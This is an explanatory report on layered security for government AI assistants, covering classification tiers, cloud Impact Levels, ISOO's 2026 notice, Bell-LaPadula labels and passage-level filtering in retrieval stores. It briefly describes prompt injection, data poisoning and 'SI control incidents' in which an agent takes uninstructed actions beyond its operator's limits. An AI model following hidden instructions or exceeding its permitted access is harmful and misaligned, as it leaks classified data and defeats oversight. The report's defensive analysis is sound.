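# Layered security for government AI systems: classification, zero-trust access and key management

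## What is layered security, and what must it protect in a government AI system?

Layered security, often called defence in depth, means protecting a computer system with several different safeguards, so that one failure does not expose the data. Governments have long applied it to the networks that carry their secrets. Agencies, including the US Defense Department, now also run large language models (AI systems that answer questions in ordinary prose) on networks that hold sensitive and classified records. These systems are useful because they can search thousands of documents and summarise them in seconds, but that same ability creates a new way for people to see documents they should not.

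On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that for now SI covers exactly the systems that US law already defines as AI, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. An official paper on "SI agents" therefore concerns the same products as an older paper on AI agents, and the name does not imply superhuman ability. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Both terms are in use, since the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's technical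 security guidance, renamed one project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026 but left its earlier publications unchanged.

### Why agencies do not rely on one strong barrier

NIST's glossary entry *defense-in-depth* collects several official definitions. Most describe a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers at many points in an organisation. Another, from standards for industrial control systems, describes layering different kinds of technology along the routes an attacker is likely to take, so that one catches what another misses. The technologies need to differ because identical defences share the same weaknesses.

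Layered security combines several controls because no single one can stop every attack. Cutting a network off from outside connections keeps strangers out but does not stop an employee who is already inside, and a password check fails once somebody steals the password. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue from which US agencies choose their safeguards, gives two reasons for making an attacker defeat several controls. The attack takes more work, and the defenders are more likely to notice it because each extra control is another place where an intruder can trip an alarm or leave a trace. NIST also lets agencies require that controls come from different suppliers. Its example is antivirus software, which vendors update at different times, so an organisation that runs several products has a better chance that at least one will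 recognise a new virus.

One drawback of adding layers is that an attack on one control can set off lockouts and cascades of alarms in others, so NIST asks agencies to design their controls to work together. The case for layering also depends on the layers not all failing for the same reason, which is not guaranteed.

AI systems also need layered security because engineers may be unable to make the model itself proof against manipulation, in which case they have to rely on the safeguards around it. In earlier guidance on attacks against machine learning, NIST warned that no foolproof way to protect such systems existed, as SecurityWeek reported. In a new draft of that guidance, released on 9 November and focused on AI agents, NIST (2026) still refers to "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks.

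### The basic safeguards

A classification level is an official grade of the harm that disclosing information would cause. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not classified, but law or policy still requires agencies to protect it. A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level. To open a document, a cleared person must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. Software applies these rules by reading labels, which are machine-readable marks that give a document's level and the groups allowed to see it.

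A system with an air gap has no connection to outside networks. Under zero trust, the system checks every request and grants no access merely because a request comes from inside the network. Many classified systems need both, because an air gap is meant to keep intruders out, while zero trust assumes that one may already have got in.

Encryption turns data into a form that nobody can read without a key, a secret value that reverses the process. Whoever controls the keys controls who can read the data, so key management is a separate layer of security.

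### Where an AI platform holds sensitive data

A model supplied by a developer has been trained mostly on public text and has no information about a particular agency's work. Ron Wilcom, a director at the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, describes the usual remedy in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*: the platform looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question sent to the model. Software first cuts the agency's documents into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts have similar numbers. It stores the passages and embeddings in an indexed collection, the retrieval store. When a question arrives, the software converts it to an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds their text to the prompt, which is everything the model receives before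 it answers.

Sensitive data can sit at every point along this path. The prompt contains the retrieved passages, and even the question can be sensitive, since an analyst who asks about the same airfield every morning reveals what their unit is watching. Answers are harder to control. Wilcom imagines a system that retrieves a document above an analyst's clearance and uses it to write a summary. The analyst never opens the document, but the summary is still a data spill, the official term for information that has reached a person or system not authorised to have it. Ordinary file permissions do not help here, because they restrict access to the file but not to a summary of its contents.

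The retrieval store gathers in one place material that used to be spread across many folders. Wilcom wants each passage, not just each document, to carry a label giving its classification, source and any existing access restrictions, because a paragraph cut from the middle of a report loses the marking printed at the top of the page. He would also use a single index with strict filtering instead of the common practice of keeping a separate store for each kind of data. This would avoid duplicates and keep related material together, but a wrong label would do far more harm.

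Embeddings need the same protection as the passages they came from, because they preserve much of the meaning. Search depends on this, but it also lets someone who copies the embeddings test guesses against them or try to reconstruct the text. A project team may overlook the risk because embeddings look like meaningless numbers.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a less obvious place where sensitive information can be stored. If an agency trains a model further on its own records, the weights can retain fragments of those records, and no one can find and delete a fragment as they would a file. Even weights that contain no secrets are worth protecting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advises operators to pay particular attention to any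 channel through which someone could copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored. NIST also counts training data and configuration settings among the parts that need controls.

Layered security must also protect the system's by-products, including logs and caches. Wilcom asks for a log of each query that shows who asked what, which model ran, what it retrieved and which filters applied. Investigators need this record after a leak, but it may also be the most revealing file on the platform, because it shows what users wanted to know and where the answers were. Caches hold temporary copies so that the system doesn't have to do the same work twice. If two people with different permissions ask the same question, a poorly designed cache can give the second person the answer prepared for the first without checking their permissions.

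The last item is the credentials that AI agents need to act. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as searching files or sending messages. Its credentials are passwords, digital tokens or certificates that prove to other systems what it may do. A thief who copies them can reach whatever the agent could reach.

### Who or what threatens it

Foreign intelligence services are the most capable opponents, with the money and patience to stay inside a network for months. NIST says such adversaries may be more likely to break in as they grow more sophisticated, and it recommends that organisations share what they learn about attacks. An AI platform gives these services new targets, such as the retrieval store, and a new technique called prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read and the AI follows them. The attacker does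 not need to log in, because getting a document into the collection can be enough.

Insiders start with legitimate access, so the outer barriers do not apply to them. US organisations that handle classified information must run an insider threat programme, which includes monitoring what individual employees do on classified computers. NIST recommends combining those records with personnel files, because open grievances and quarrels with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. It also warns that this raises serious privacy concerns. An AI assistant probably makes the insider's job easier, because they can ask it for information instead of having to know which folder to open.

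Careless users do similar damage. For example, a user might paste a Secret paragraph into an assistant on an unclassified network, or copy an answer into an email without its marking. A system built only to detect attackers may miss both mistakes.

Compromised suppliers are dangerous because an agency brings their products into its own systems, and an air gap does little against a flaw that arrives in an approved delivery. NIST observes that few organisations now control all the technology they depend on, and its examples of supply-chain incidents include counterfeit hardware and malicious code. Attackers can get in through developers, distributors or resellers, and in AI systems also through the model and its training data. Wilcom warns of data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to skew a model's output or plant a hidden weakness, and urges agencies to test outside models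 before using them.

The newest threat is an AI agent that acts outside its task. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Prompt injection does not count as the main cause of such an incident, because an attacker gives the agent instructions. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in a conventional cyber incident a computer system is the target. The agent might send an unauthorised message to an outsider or exploit an administrator's configuration mistake. The three agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit such mistakes frequently.

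Their advice is voluntary and mainly for companies that train and test advanced agents, although they add that it may suit organisations that deploy them. The preparations they recommend are standard security practice: defence in depth, zero trust, careful management of credentials and least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. It is less settled who should do what when an agent misbehaves. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a May meeting with more than 400 participants, leaves the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users for future work.

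### One question and three documents

Suppose that an analyst with a Secret clearance uses an assistant on a Secret network. The analyst asks what has changed at a certain airfield since June. The retrieval store holds three documents that bear on the question:

- D1 is CUI, a maintenance contractor's schedule.
- D2 is Secret, an intelligence summary.
- D3 is also Secret, but only members of a project group called KITE may read it, and the analyst does not belong to KITE.

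A correct answer draws on D1 and D2 and contains nothing from D3, not even a hint that D3 exists. The layers act in roughly this order:

| Step | Layer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network isolation | The analyst reaches the assistant over the Secret network, which nobody on the internet can enter directly. |
| 2 | Zero trust | The platform checks the analyst's identity and device, although the request comes from inside. |
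| 3 | Clearance | An access check compares the analyst's clearance with the level of each document, and all three pass. |
| 4 | Need to know | A filter compares the labels with the analyst's groups and removes D3 before the model receives anything. |
| 5 | Encryption and keys | The store obtains the keys it needs, decrypts the passages from D1 and D2 and sends them to the model over an encrypted connection. |
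| 6 | Agent limits | If the assistant uses a tool, such as a file search, it works with permissions no wider than the analyst's. |
| 7 | Labelling | Software marks the finished answer Secret, the highest level among its sources. |
| 8 | Logging | The platform records the question, the documents it used and the filters it applied, and protects that record as Secret too. |

A side effect of mixing levels is that once an answer includes the contents of both D1 and D2, the analyst cannot simply send it to the contractor who wrote D1.

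D3 is the harder case because the analyst has the right clearance and is on the right network. Only the fourth step, and the sixth if the assistant searches for files, can keep D3 from the analyst, and both depend on its label. If a clerk loaded D3 into the store without its KITE label, all eight steps could run as designed and the analyst would still read KITE's secrets in the answer.

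## How is government data sorted into tiers, and which AI systems may hold each tier?

The KITE document in the airfield example stays hidden only if somebody has labelled it correctly. In the United States, people label classified documents under Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which defines the three classification levels and who may assign them.

### How expected harm sets the level

Only designated officials, known as original classification authorities, may initially classify information. They choose the level by estimating how much its disclosure would harm national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, such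 as military plans or intelligence sources. Officials may not classify information to conceal a breach of the law or to spare an agency embarrassment. If they seriously doubt that it needs classifying, they must leave it unclassified, and if they are unsure between two levels, they must choose the lower.

No formula separates "serious" damage from "exceptionally grave" damage, so two careful officials can disagree. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* describes a familiar pattern in which the State Department approves a document for release and the CIA overrules it.

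Most labels come from derivative classification, by people who don't make that judgement themselves. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, list the sources and add their own name or identifier. An AI assistant that summarises Secret reports does the same work, but the rule covers only "persons", so the user who asked for the summary is presumably responsible for its label. Authors must also mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level. These marks are meant for human readers, but they can also supply the labels that a retrieval store needs for each passage.

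Officials label information CUI if law or policy requires its protection, as it often does for personal data or police investigations. Unlike classified information, CUI is not graded by potential harm. Agencies used to invent their own markings for such material, more than 100 in all according to the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA, 2016). Obama's *Executive Order 13556* (2010) replaced them with one public registry of categories. An AI platform's filter may still miss an older document if it does not recognise its marking.

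Since 2014 Britain has had three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, with no Confidential tier. Nearly all routine government business is OFFICIAL. Staff add SENSITIVE where information needs tighter handling, and this marking is the nearest British equivalent of CUI. The British tiers also depend on who might attack, so SECRET is for information that needs defending against determined and highly capable opponents. Australia's PROTECTED level, which is below its SECRET and TOP SECRET, covers information whose release would damage the national interest, an organisation or a person. The two levels below PROTECTED are OFFICIAL: Sensitive and, at the bottom, OFFICIAL.

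An American agency that receives a document from an allied government may keep the original marking or replace it with a US one that gives at least as much protection. Software that filters an American retrieval store may therefore have to interpret British labels, including OFFICIAL, which has no exact American counterpart.

### When harmless documents add up to a secret

Labels on individual documents do not show what the documents reveal together. Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if that connection meets the usual harm test. For example, a maintenance schedule, a fuel order and a leave roster might each be harmless, but together they could show the week when an air base will have almost no aircraft ready to fly.

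Piecing together a sensitive picture from unclassified files used to take time, access to several offices' records and a reason to look, which served as an unofficial safeguard. An AI assistant can do it in seconds for someone who only wanted a summary and doesn't know that the answer is more sensitive than its sources. Software that gives each answer the highest level found among its sources will always wrongly label such an answer unclassified, because all its sources are unclassified. Someone with the authority to classify the combination has to make a new judgement, and that person is unlikely to be watching when the answer appears.

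The order already requires agencies to write classification guides, which tell staff how to label particular subjects. A filter could compare answers with those guides to catch combinations that agencies had foreseen, but it would miss any others.

There is no official count of how often AI summaries cross this line, but the volume of use suggests it could happen daily. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that about 500,000 staff use generative AI "pretty much every day". If each asked one question a day and one answer in 100,000 revealed a classified combination, there would be five such answers a day on a network that is not allowed to hold them.

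### Which cloud may hold which data

The Defense Department uses Impact Levels to grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold and the damage a failure could do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the rules. The levels below come from DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), except Level 7, which is not in the guide.

| Impact Level | Data it may hold | Main condition |
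|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data that is not CUI | Users connect over the internet, and the provider guards the boundary |
| 4 | CUI | The cloud connects to the department's network through a monitored access point |
| 5 | CUI that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for Level 4, with stricter security requirements |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Only government clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks |
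| 7 (semi-official) | Data above Secret | DISA's public guides set no conditions |

The numbering has gaps because DISA merged Levels 1 and 3 into Levels 2 and 4, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported at the time. DISA has published requirements for Level 6 clouds but nothing comparable for Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". An early version of the rules had a section on clouds for information above Secret, but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

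From Level 4 upwards, a cloud's administrators must be US citizens, US nationals or other "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. Developers may not copy CUI to their corporate networks or to a Level 2 cloud. An AI company that studies users' conversations to improve its product would have to stop doing so, at least for conversations that contain CUI.

An Impact Level describes the cloud service, not the behaviour of the model running on it. A Level 5 assistant runs on infrastructure that the department trusts with CUI, but the assistant could still show one user's CUI to another user who has no need to know it.

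### Who approves an AI system, and against which list

Before a platform may run, a senior official must grant it an authorisation to operate (ATO), which formally accepts the security risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For commercial clouds, the Defense Department splits this decision in two. According to DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), DISA first assesses the service and, if satisfied, grants it a provisional authorisation at a particular Impact Level. A programme that wants to use the service then needs its own ATO from an official who considers the risk to that programme's data.

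The provisional authorisation covers one service, not everything its provider sells. An AI assistant built on an approved cloud inherits the cloud's safeguards but still needs its own assessment, because the application has to meet many of the same requirements. The assistant also inherits the cloud's problems, and may lose its authorisation if the cloud does.

Assessors work from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Officials choose a baseline, a standard set of controls for a given degree of risk, and fill in the details. For example, one control limits failed logins but lets officials set the number. For Levels 4 to 6, DISA allows administrators three failures before somebody has to unlock the account. Ordinary users get ten if the system slows repeated attempts, and their accounts unlock automatically after 30 minutes.

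An ATO does not certify that a system is safe. DISA says that applying every setting it recommends would still not guarantee a "100 percent secure" system. AI makes the official's judgement harder because suppliers often replace their models. A new model can behave differently from the one the assessors examined, even if the servers, passwords and network stay the same.

NIST is preparing overlays for SP 800-53 because the document was not written with language models in mind. An overlay is a selection of controls, with added guidance, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Its project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026.

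The outline covers predictive AI and works through two examples, forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. Neither is much like an assistant that searches classified reports. NIST (2026) intended to publish its first full drafts by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The generative AI volume would follow the predictive AI volume, and the agent volume would come last.

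The sample entries suggest that the overlays will mostly explain existing controls. For example, the draft applies least privilege to models and data pipelines as well as to people, which is useful because administrators may not think of a model as holding permissions. The draft also assumes that a system needs only the "moderate" baseline, though NIST has invited objections to this. DISA bases Levels 5 and 6 on high requirements for confidentiality and integrity, so if the assumption stays, officials who approve classified systems will have to add to the overlays themselves. Until the overlays appear, those officials have to work out how the general catalogue applies to a language model.

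### The 2026 rule on what staff may type into an AI system

Approval rules apply to the people who build and buy systems, while a separate rule applies to everyone who uses them. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises the handling of both classified information and CUI. Its Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March, prohibits agency staff from entering either into AI systems that are "Internet-enabled", that connect to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or that are "otherwise connected" to environments without the right accreditation (ISOO, 2026).

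The ban makes sense, but ISOO drafted it loosely. Read strictly, the ban covers any system connected to outside infrastructure, which would rule out CUI on the commercial clouds that DISA allows at Levels 4 and 5. The word "otherwise" supports a narrower reading, in which the ban applies only if the outside connection leads to an unaccredited environment. Agencies that use those clouds presumably rely on this reading. The sentence also lacks a "not", so it literally bans systems connected to environments that "meet the standards for protection of CUI", which is the reverse of what ISOO must have meant.

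ISOO describes three types of AI system to help agencies decide what to allow. An open system takes in new information, may learn from it and can answer the same question differently over time. ("Open" here does not refer to whether a model's weights are published.) A closed system changes only when its developers or administrators change it, and its answers are largely predictable. A one-way system, which ISOO also calls "asymmetric", takes in outside information but does not use or pass on what the user provides beyond the session or a boundary that the administrator sets.

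These types do not fit current technology well, because each combines properties that often occur separately. A language model on a government network usually has fixed weights, which makes it closed. Yet its word choice is normally partly random, so the same question can produce different answers, which ISOO treats as a sign of an open system. If staff add new documents to its retrieval store each morning, its inputs are not fixed either. Predictability also has little to do with secrecy, since a predictable program can still send everything users type to a foreign server.

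The one-way type comes closest to what a security officer needs to know, but it can also mislead. An assistant that looks things up on the public web must send out search queries, which can be as revealing as the analyst's own questions. A system that receives outside data only in scheduled deliveries avoids this problem but is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

ISOO's ban depends on whether an AI system runs on an accredited computer or network, not on the system's type. It covers a closed system on an unaccredited laptop but not a system that learns from its users on an accredited Secret network, although training a model on classified data creates its own risks. ISOO presents the types only as an aid to discussion and says the definitions are still evolving, and agencies would be wise to treat them that way. If a vendor calls its product "closed," an agency still knows little about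 where prompts go, who keeps them, or whether the vendor will later train on them.

### What runs where

The Defense Department's main AI platform for unclassified work is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three have Level 5 approval, so staff may use them with CUI but not with classified information. Harper reports that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform by September. About 80,000 personnel were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

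Commercial models were already running on classified networks before the department announced any general programme. Anthropic's Claude ran there as part of Maven, a military data system built by the contractor Palantir. The department then fell out with Anthropic because the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some Maven users now work with ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

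On 1 May 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some develop models, while others mainly supply chips or cloud services.

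A company can have an agreement before its product is running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising contract details, and the announcement gave no dates. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* quotes a department official who wanted GenAI.mil to expand to Levels 6 and 7. Harper reports that nearly five months later, another official still described the wider rollout of frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks as a plan. The plan also includes special access programmes, which admit fewer people than an ordinary Top Secret clearance would.

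Staff may also find the approved tools slower than the ones they use at home. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox, and other software could not connect to it. Those limits probably reduce the harm a misused assistant can do, but they may also tempt people to paste government text into a private account, which ISOO's notice forbids. The official did not describe doing so.

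### Wrong labels, and AI that writes them

All these rules assume that the data carries the right label, but nobody knows how often it does. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, ISOO counted 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. ISOO then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data was so poor. With more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, one official's mistake can spread to hundreds of documents whose authors all followed the rules.

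If a document's label is too low, an AI platform may show the document to people who should not see it. A label that is too high makes the platform withhold the document from people who need it. They then get poorer answers and may never find out why, because a well-designed assistant does not reveal that a hidden document exists.

The Pentagon wants AI to do some of the labelling. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. A small deployment is due within six months, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. If the pilot works, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. By 24 November, Federal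 News Network was reporting a rollout in *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

The first argument for the pilot is that the present system works badly. In August an Air Force notice to industry described hundreds of officials using outdated software, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg argues in the memo that wrong classifications slow innovation and stop others from using vital data. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that the memo is right about over-classification. Wallin thinks automation could reduce labelling mistakes, and that for most information a mistake would not matter very much. Over-classification can also keep information from allies who need it during a joint operation.

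Wallin worries most that AI could also mislabel information faster than people do. A system that labelled 99% of the backlog's pages correctly would still get 1.4 million wrong. Human mistakes tend to be scattered, while a model that handles one kind of document incorrectly may mislabel every document of that kind. If ACME becomes the single reference, staff across the department would copy its mistakes in good faith.

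Wallin also points to the compilation problem. Faster declassification makes more harmless-looking fragments public, and an adversary can piece them together. An AI that judges one page at a time would miss this risk. Information that reaches allies more quickly may also end up on networks with weaker security than the Pentagon's.

Under the 2009 order, an authorised official still has to make each original classification decision and be able to describe the expected damage from disclosure. ACME could propose a level for the official to approve. This approval is a useful check only if officials have time to read what they approve, but the system's main attraction is that it works faster than they can. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's questions about which AI models the pilot would use or whether it had concerns about using AI on sensitive information.

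A single accuracy score would be a poor way to judge the pilot. Over-classification is so common that a system could raise its score just by lowering labels, and a few of those labels might be on documents like D3. The Pentagon would need experienced officials to label a sample of documents without seeing ACME's answers, and then count the labels ACME set too low separately from those it set too high.

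## How do clearance, need to know and role decide what a user may read?

Once a document has a label, software still has to decide whether a person may read it. The best-known rule for this grew out of Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), a report from the research organisation MITRE. Bell and LaPadula wanted to describe security precisely enough to reason about it mathematically. The rule compares only the labels of the person and the document, and takes no account of anything else about them or the reason for the request.

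### The Bell–LaPadula rules

In this model a label is a pair, made up of a level and a set of groups. People have labels as well as documents, and a person's label gives their clearance and the groups they belong to. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) sets out a simplified version that rests on a comparison known as dominance:

- Label A dominates label B when level(A) ≥ level(B) and groups(A) ⊇ groups(B). In words, A's level is at least as high as B's, and A includes every group that B includes.
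- A user may read a document only if label(user) dominates label(document).
- A user may write to a document only if label(document) dominates label(user).

Engineers shorten the last two rules to "no read up" and "no write down". The analyst in the airfield example has a Secret clearance and belongs to no groups, so their label is (Secret, no groups). CUI is not a classification level, but the model ranks every document on a single scale, so we assume the platform places CUI just below Confidential.

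| Document | Label | May the analyst read it? | May the analyst write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | (CUI, no groups) | Yes | No |
| D2 | (Secret, no groups) | Yes | Yes |
| D3 | (Secret, KITE) | No | Yes |

A Top Secret official outside KITE cannot read D3 either, because a higher level does not make up for a missing group.

The last column lets the analyst write to a file they cannot read and stops them writing to one they can. The aim is to keep information from moving to a lower level, and Sandhu explains why this is needed with an example of three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but does not want Harry to see it. Dick is honest, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. While Dick works, the editor secretly copies the file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Tom's permissions cover only the original, so they do not stop Harry from reading the copy.

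Now suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearances and Harry has none. When Dick opens the Secret file, the editor runs with a Secret label, so it can write the copy only to a file that is Secret or higher, which Harry cannot open. But if Harry also had a Secret clearance, levels alone would not stop him, and Tom would need a group such as KITE. An AI assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a document is much like Harry's editor.

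Sandhu applies the write rule to programs but not to people, who are trusted not to leak information. In Rushby's *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (1986), a user has a fixed clearance but can choose to operate at a lower current level. The analyst could therefore write to the contractor by opening a session at the CUI level, where the assistant would find D1 but not D2.

### What the rules leave out

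The model protects the secrecy of data but not its integrity, meaning its accuracy and freedom from tampering. Because the model lets users write to higher levels, someone with a low clearance could damage a Secret file without seeing it. Many systems avoid this by letting programs write only at their own level. The gap matters more when an AI reads the files, because anyone allowed to add documents to a higher-level retrieval store can plant a prompt injection there.

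Ken Biba proposed integrity rules that mirror Bell and LaPadula's. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to data no more trustworthy than itself. Strict use of these rules would stop a trusted assistant from reading a stranger's email, which is a large part of what people want an assistant to do. Sandhu also warns against using one label for both secrecy and integrity, because programs could then read and write only at their own label. Systems that need both give each file two labels.

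The rules also don't cover covert channels, which pass information through something not designed for communication. In Sandhu's example, a Secret program uses up a lot of memory and then releases it, while an unclassified program on the same machine measures how much is free. Each change can carry one bit. Sandhu says such channels can carry several million bits per second if engineers make no effort to limit them.

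American evaluation criteria from the 1980s set a leakage threshold of about one bit per second. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the early Multics operating system, points out in Neumann's *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024) that this rate is enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes.

A system can follow both rules and still protect nothing. Pavlovic and Seidel's *Security Science (SecSci)* (2025) describes a case in which every user has the top clearance and every document has the lowest level. Under the model, this counts as a "secure state" because nobody is reading up or writing down.

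### Why a role is not enough

Most office systems use role-based access control instead of Bell–LaPadula labels. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, and people receive them by holding that role. This saves work, because a new airfield analyst gets the right folders on the first day without anyone granting access to each one.

A role alone may not separate D2 from D3. Both are intelligence on the same airfield, so both might sit in a folder that the role "airfield analyst" opens. Every airfield analyst would then get both documents or neither. Metere's *enclawed* (2026), which describes security software that Metere develops for AI assistants, rejects roles as the main control because they don't account for how sensitive the data is.

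An administrator could split the role into "airfield analyst, Secret" and "airfield analyst, Secret, KITE", but the number of roles soon becomes unmanageable. Sandhu describes a scheme, based on military practice, with four levels and eight groups. It allows 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels but used only 21. If ten jobs each needed a version for all 21 labels, the administrator would have to maintain 210 roles, compared with ten roles and 21 labels if the labels were kept separate.

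Attribute-based access control avoids this by using facts about the user, device, data and situation to decide each request. A rule for the airfield might allow reading if the user's label dominates the document's, the user is currently assigned to that airfield, and the request comes from an approved device.

The assignment condition matters because group membership only approximates need to know. A member of KITE may be able to open every KITE document, including hundreds that have nothing to do with their work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a civilian example of a tighter rule: an insurance officer may see claim 4471 because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. An intelligence agency could tie access to assigned tasks in the same way, if someone keeps the assignments up to date.

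Metere argues that attribute rules are harder to verify formally and can drift from the intended policy, whereas checking dominance only requires comparing two numbers and confirming that one set contains another. Metere's software therefore uses Bell–LaPadula as the main rule and attributes for finer distinctions. This seems the right order for classified data, because a mistake in a complicated attribute rule could then deny access or fail to narrow it, but could not override the label.

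Some researchers propose letting a language model make the decision. Zisad's *LLMAC* (2026) reports that a small trained model decided correctly 98.5% of the time, against 58.5% for an attribute-based system and 14.5% for a role-based one. The test used 10,000 artificial records based on the rules of a homework system. A program worked out the correct answers by applying those rules, so ordinary software could already get every case right. The other two systems probably scored low because they contained so little of the policy. *ARBITER* (2025), which adds AI filters to role-based control, reached 85% accuracy on artificial data and acknowledges that this is not yet good enough to deploy.

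Even at 98.5% accuracy, a model makes a mistake about once in every 67 requests. A model might suggest labels or flag strange requests, but it should not replace a rule that a few lines of code can apply exactly.

### From a question to a labelled answer

To apply these rules in an AI assistant, engineers have to carry the labels through every stage of retrieval, so the data must be labeled well before anyone asks a question. The CISO Council's *Federal Zero Trust Data Security Guide* (2024), by a group that includes US agencies' security and data officers, tells agencies to find, list, categorize and label their sensitive data so that software can protect it automatically. Without those labels, an assistant has no basis for filtering what it retrieves for each user.

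When the platform cuts a document into passages, it copies the document's label to each passage and to the embedding made from it. This is a safer default than using the markings on individual paragraphs, because a passage may span two paragraphs and the software may misread a marking. The drawback is that fewer people can see the harmless parts of a Secret report.

When the analyst asks what has changed at the airfield since June, the platform gets their label from the agency's identity system. It must not take the label from the question, because anyone could type that they belong to KITE. The filter then reduces the collection to passages whose labels the analyst's label dominates. The search then looks for the closest matches among those passages, which include D1 and D2 but not D3.

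*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, recommends checking permissions again just before the text goes to the model, because ordinary permission rules do little to control what a model writes once it has the text. The review also describes software that removes sensitive details, such as personal data, from passages the user is allowed to see only in part. Relying on this software is riskier for intelligence reports, where a paragraph can identify a source without naming anyone.

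Finally, the platform has to label the answer. Sandhu gives the rule for combining two labels, which takes the higher level and all the groups from both:

label(A and B together) = (the higher of level(A) and level(B), groups(A) ∪ groups(B))

The answer from D1 and D2 is labelled (Secret, no groups), so the analyst may read it. If D3 had also gone into the prompt, the answer would be labelled (Secret, KITE), and the analyst's label would not dominate it. As a last check, the platform can hold back any answer whose label is not dominated by the user's. This would catch errors made by a faulty filter, but it would not catch a document that is missing its KITE label.

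The calculation should include every passage the model received, even those the answer does not cite, because nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced the wording. It should also include earlier turns of the conversation. If a KITE member asks about D3 and then asks for help with a leave request, the second answer is still (Secret, KITE) unless they start a new session. Labels therefore tend to rise, and users may come to ignore them.

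Besides groups, some labels list the countries allowed to receive a document. When documents are combined, their groups are merged, but the result may go only to countries that appear on every document's list. If one report may go to Britain and Australia and another to Britain and Canada, a summary of both may go only to Britain. Software that merged the country lists as it merges groups would send the summary to all three. Metere's labels have a separate slot for such restrictions, although the paper's dominance formula does not test it.

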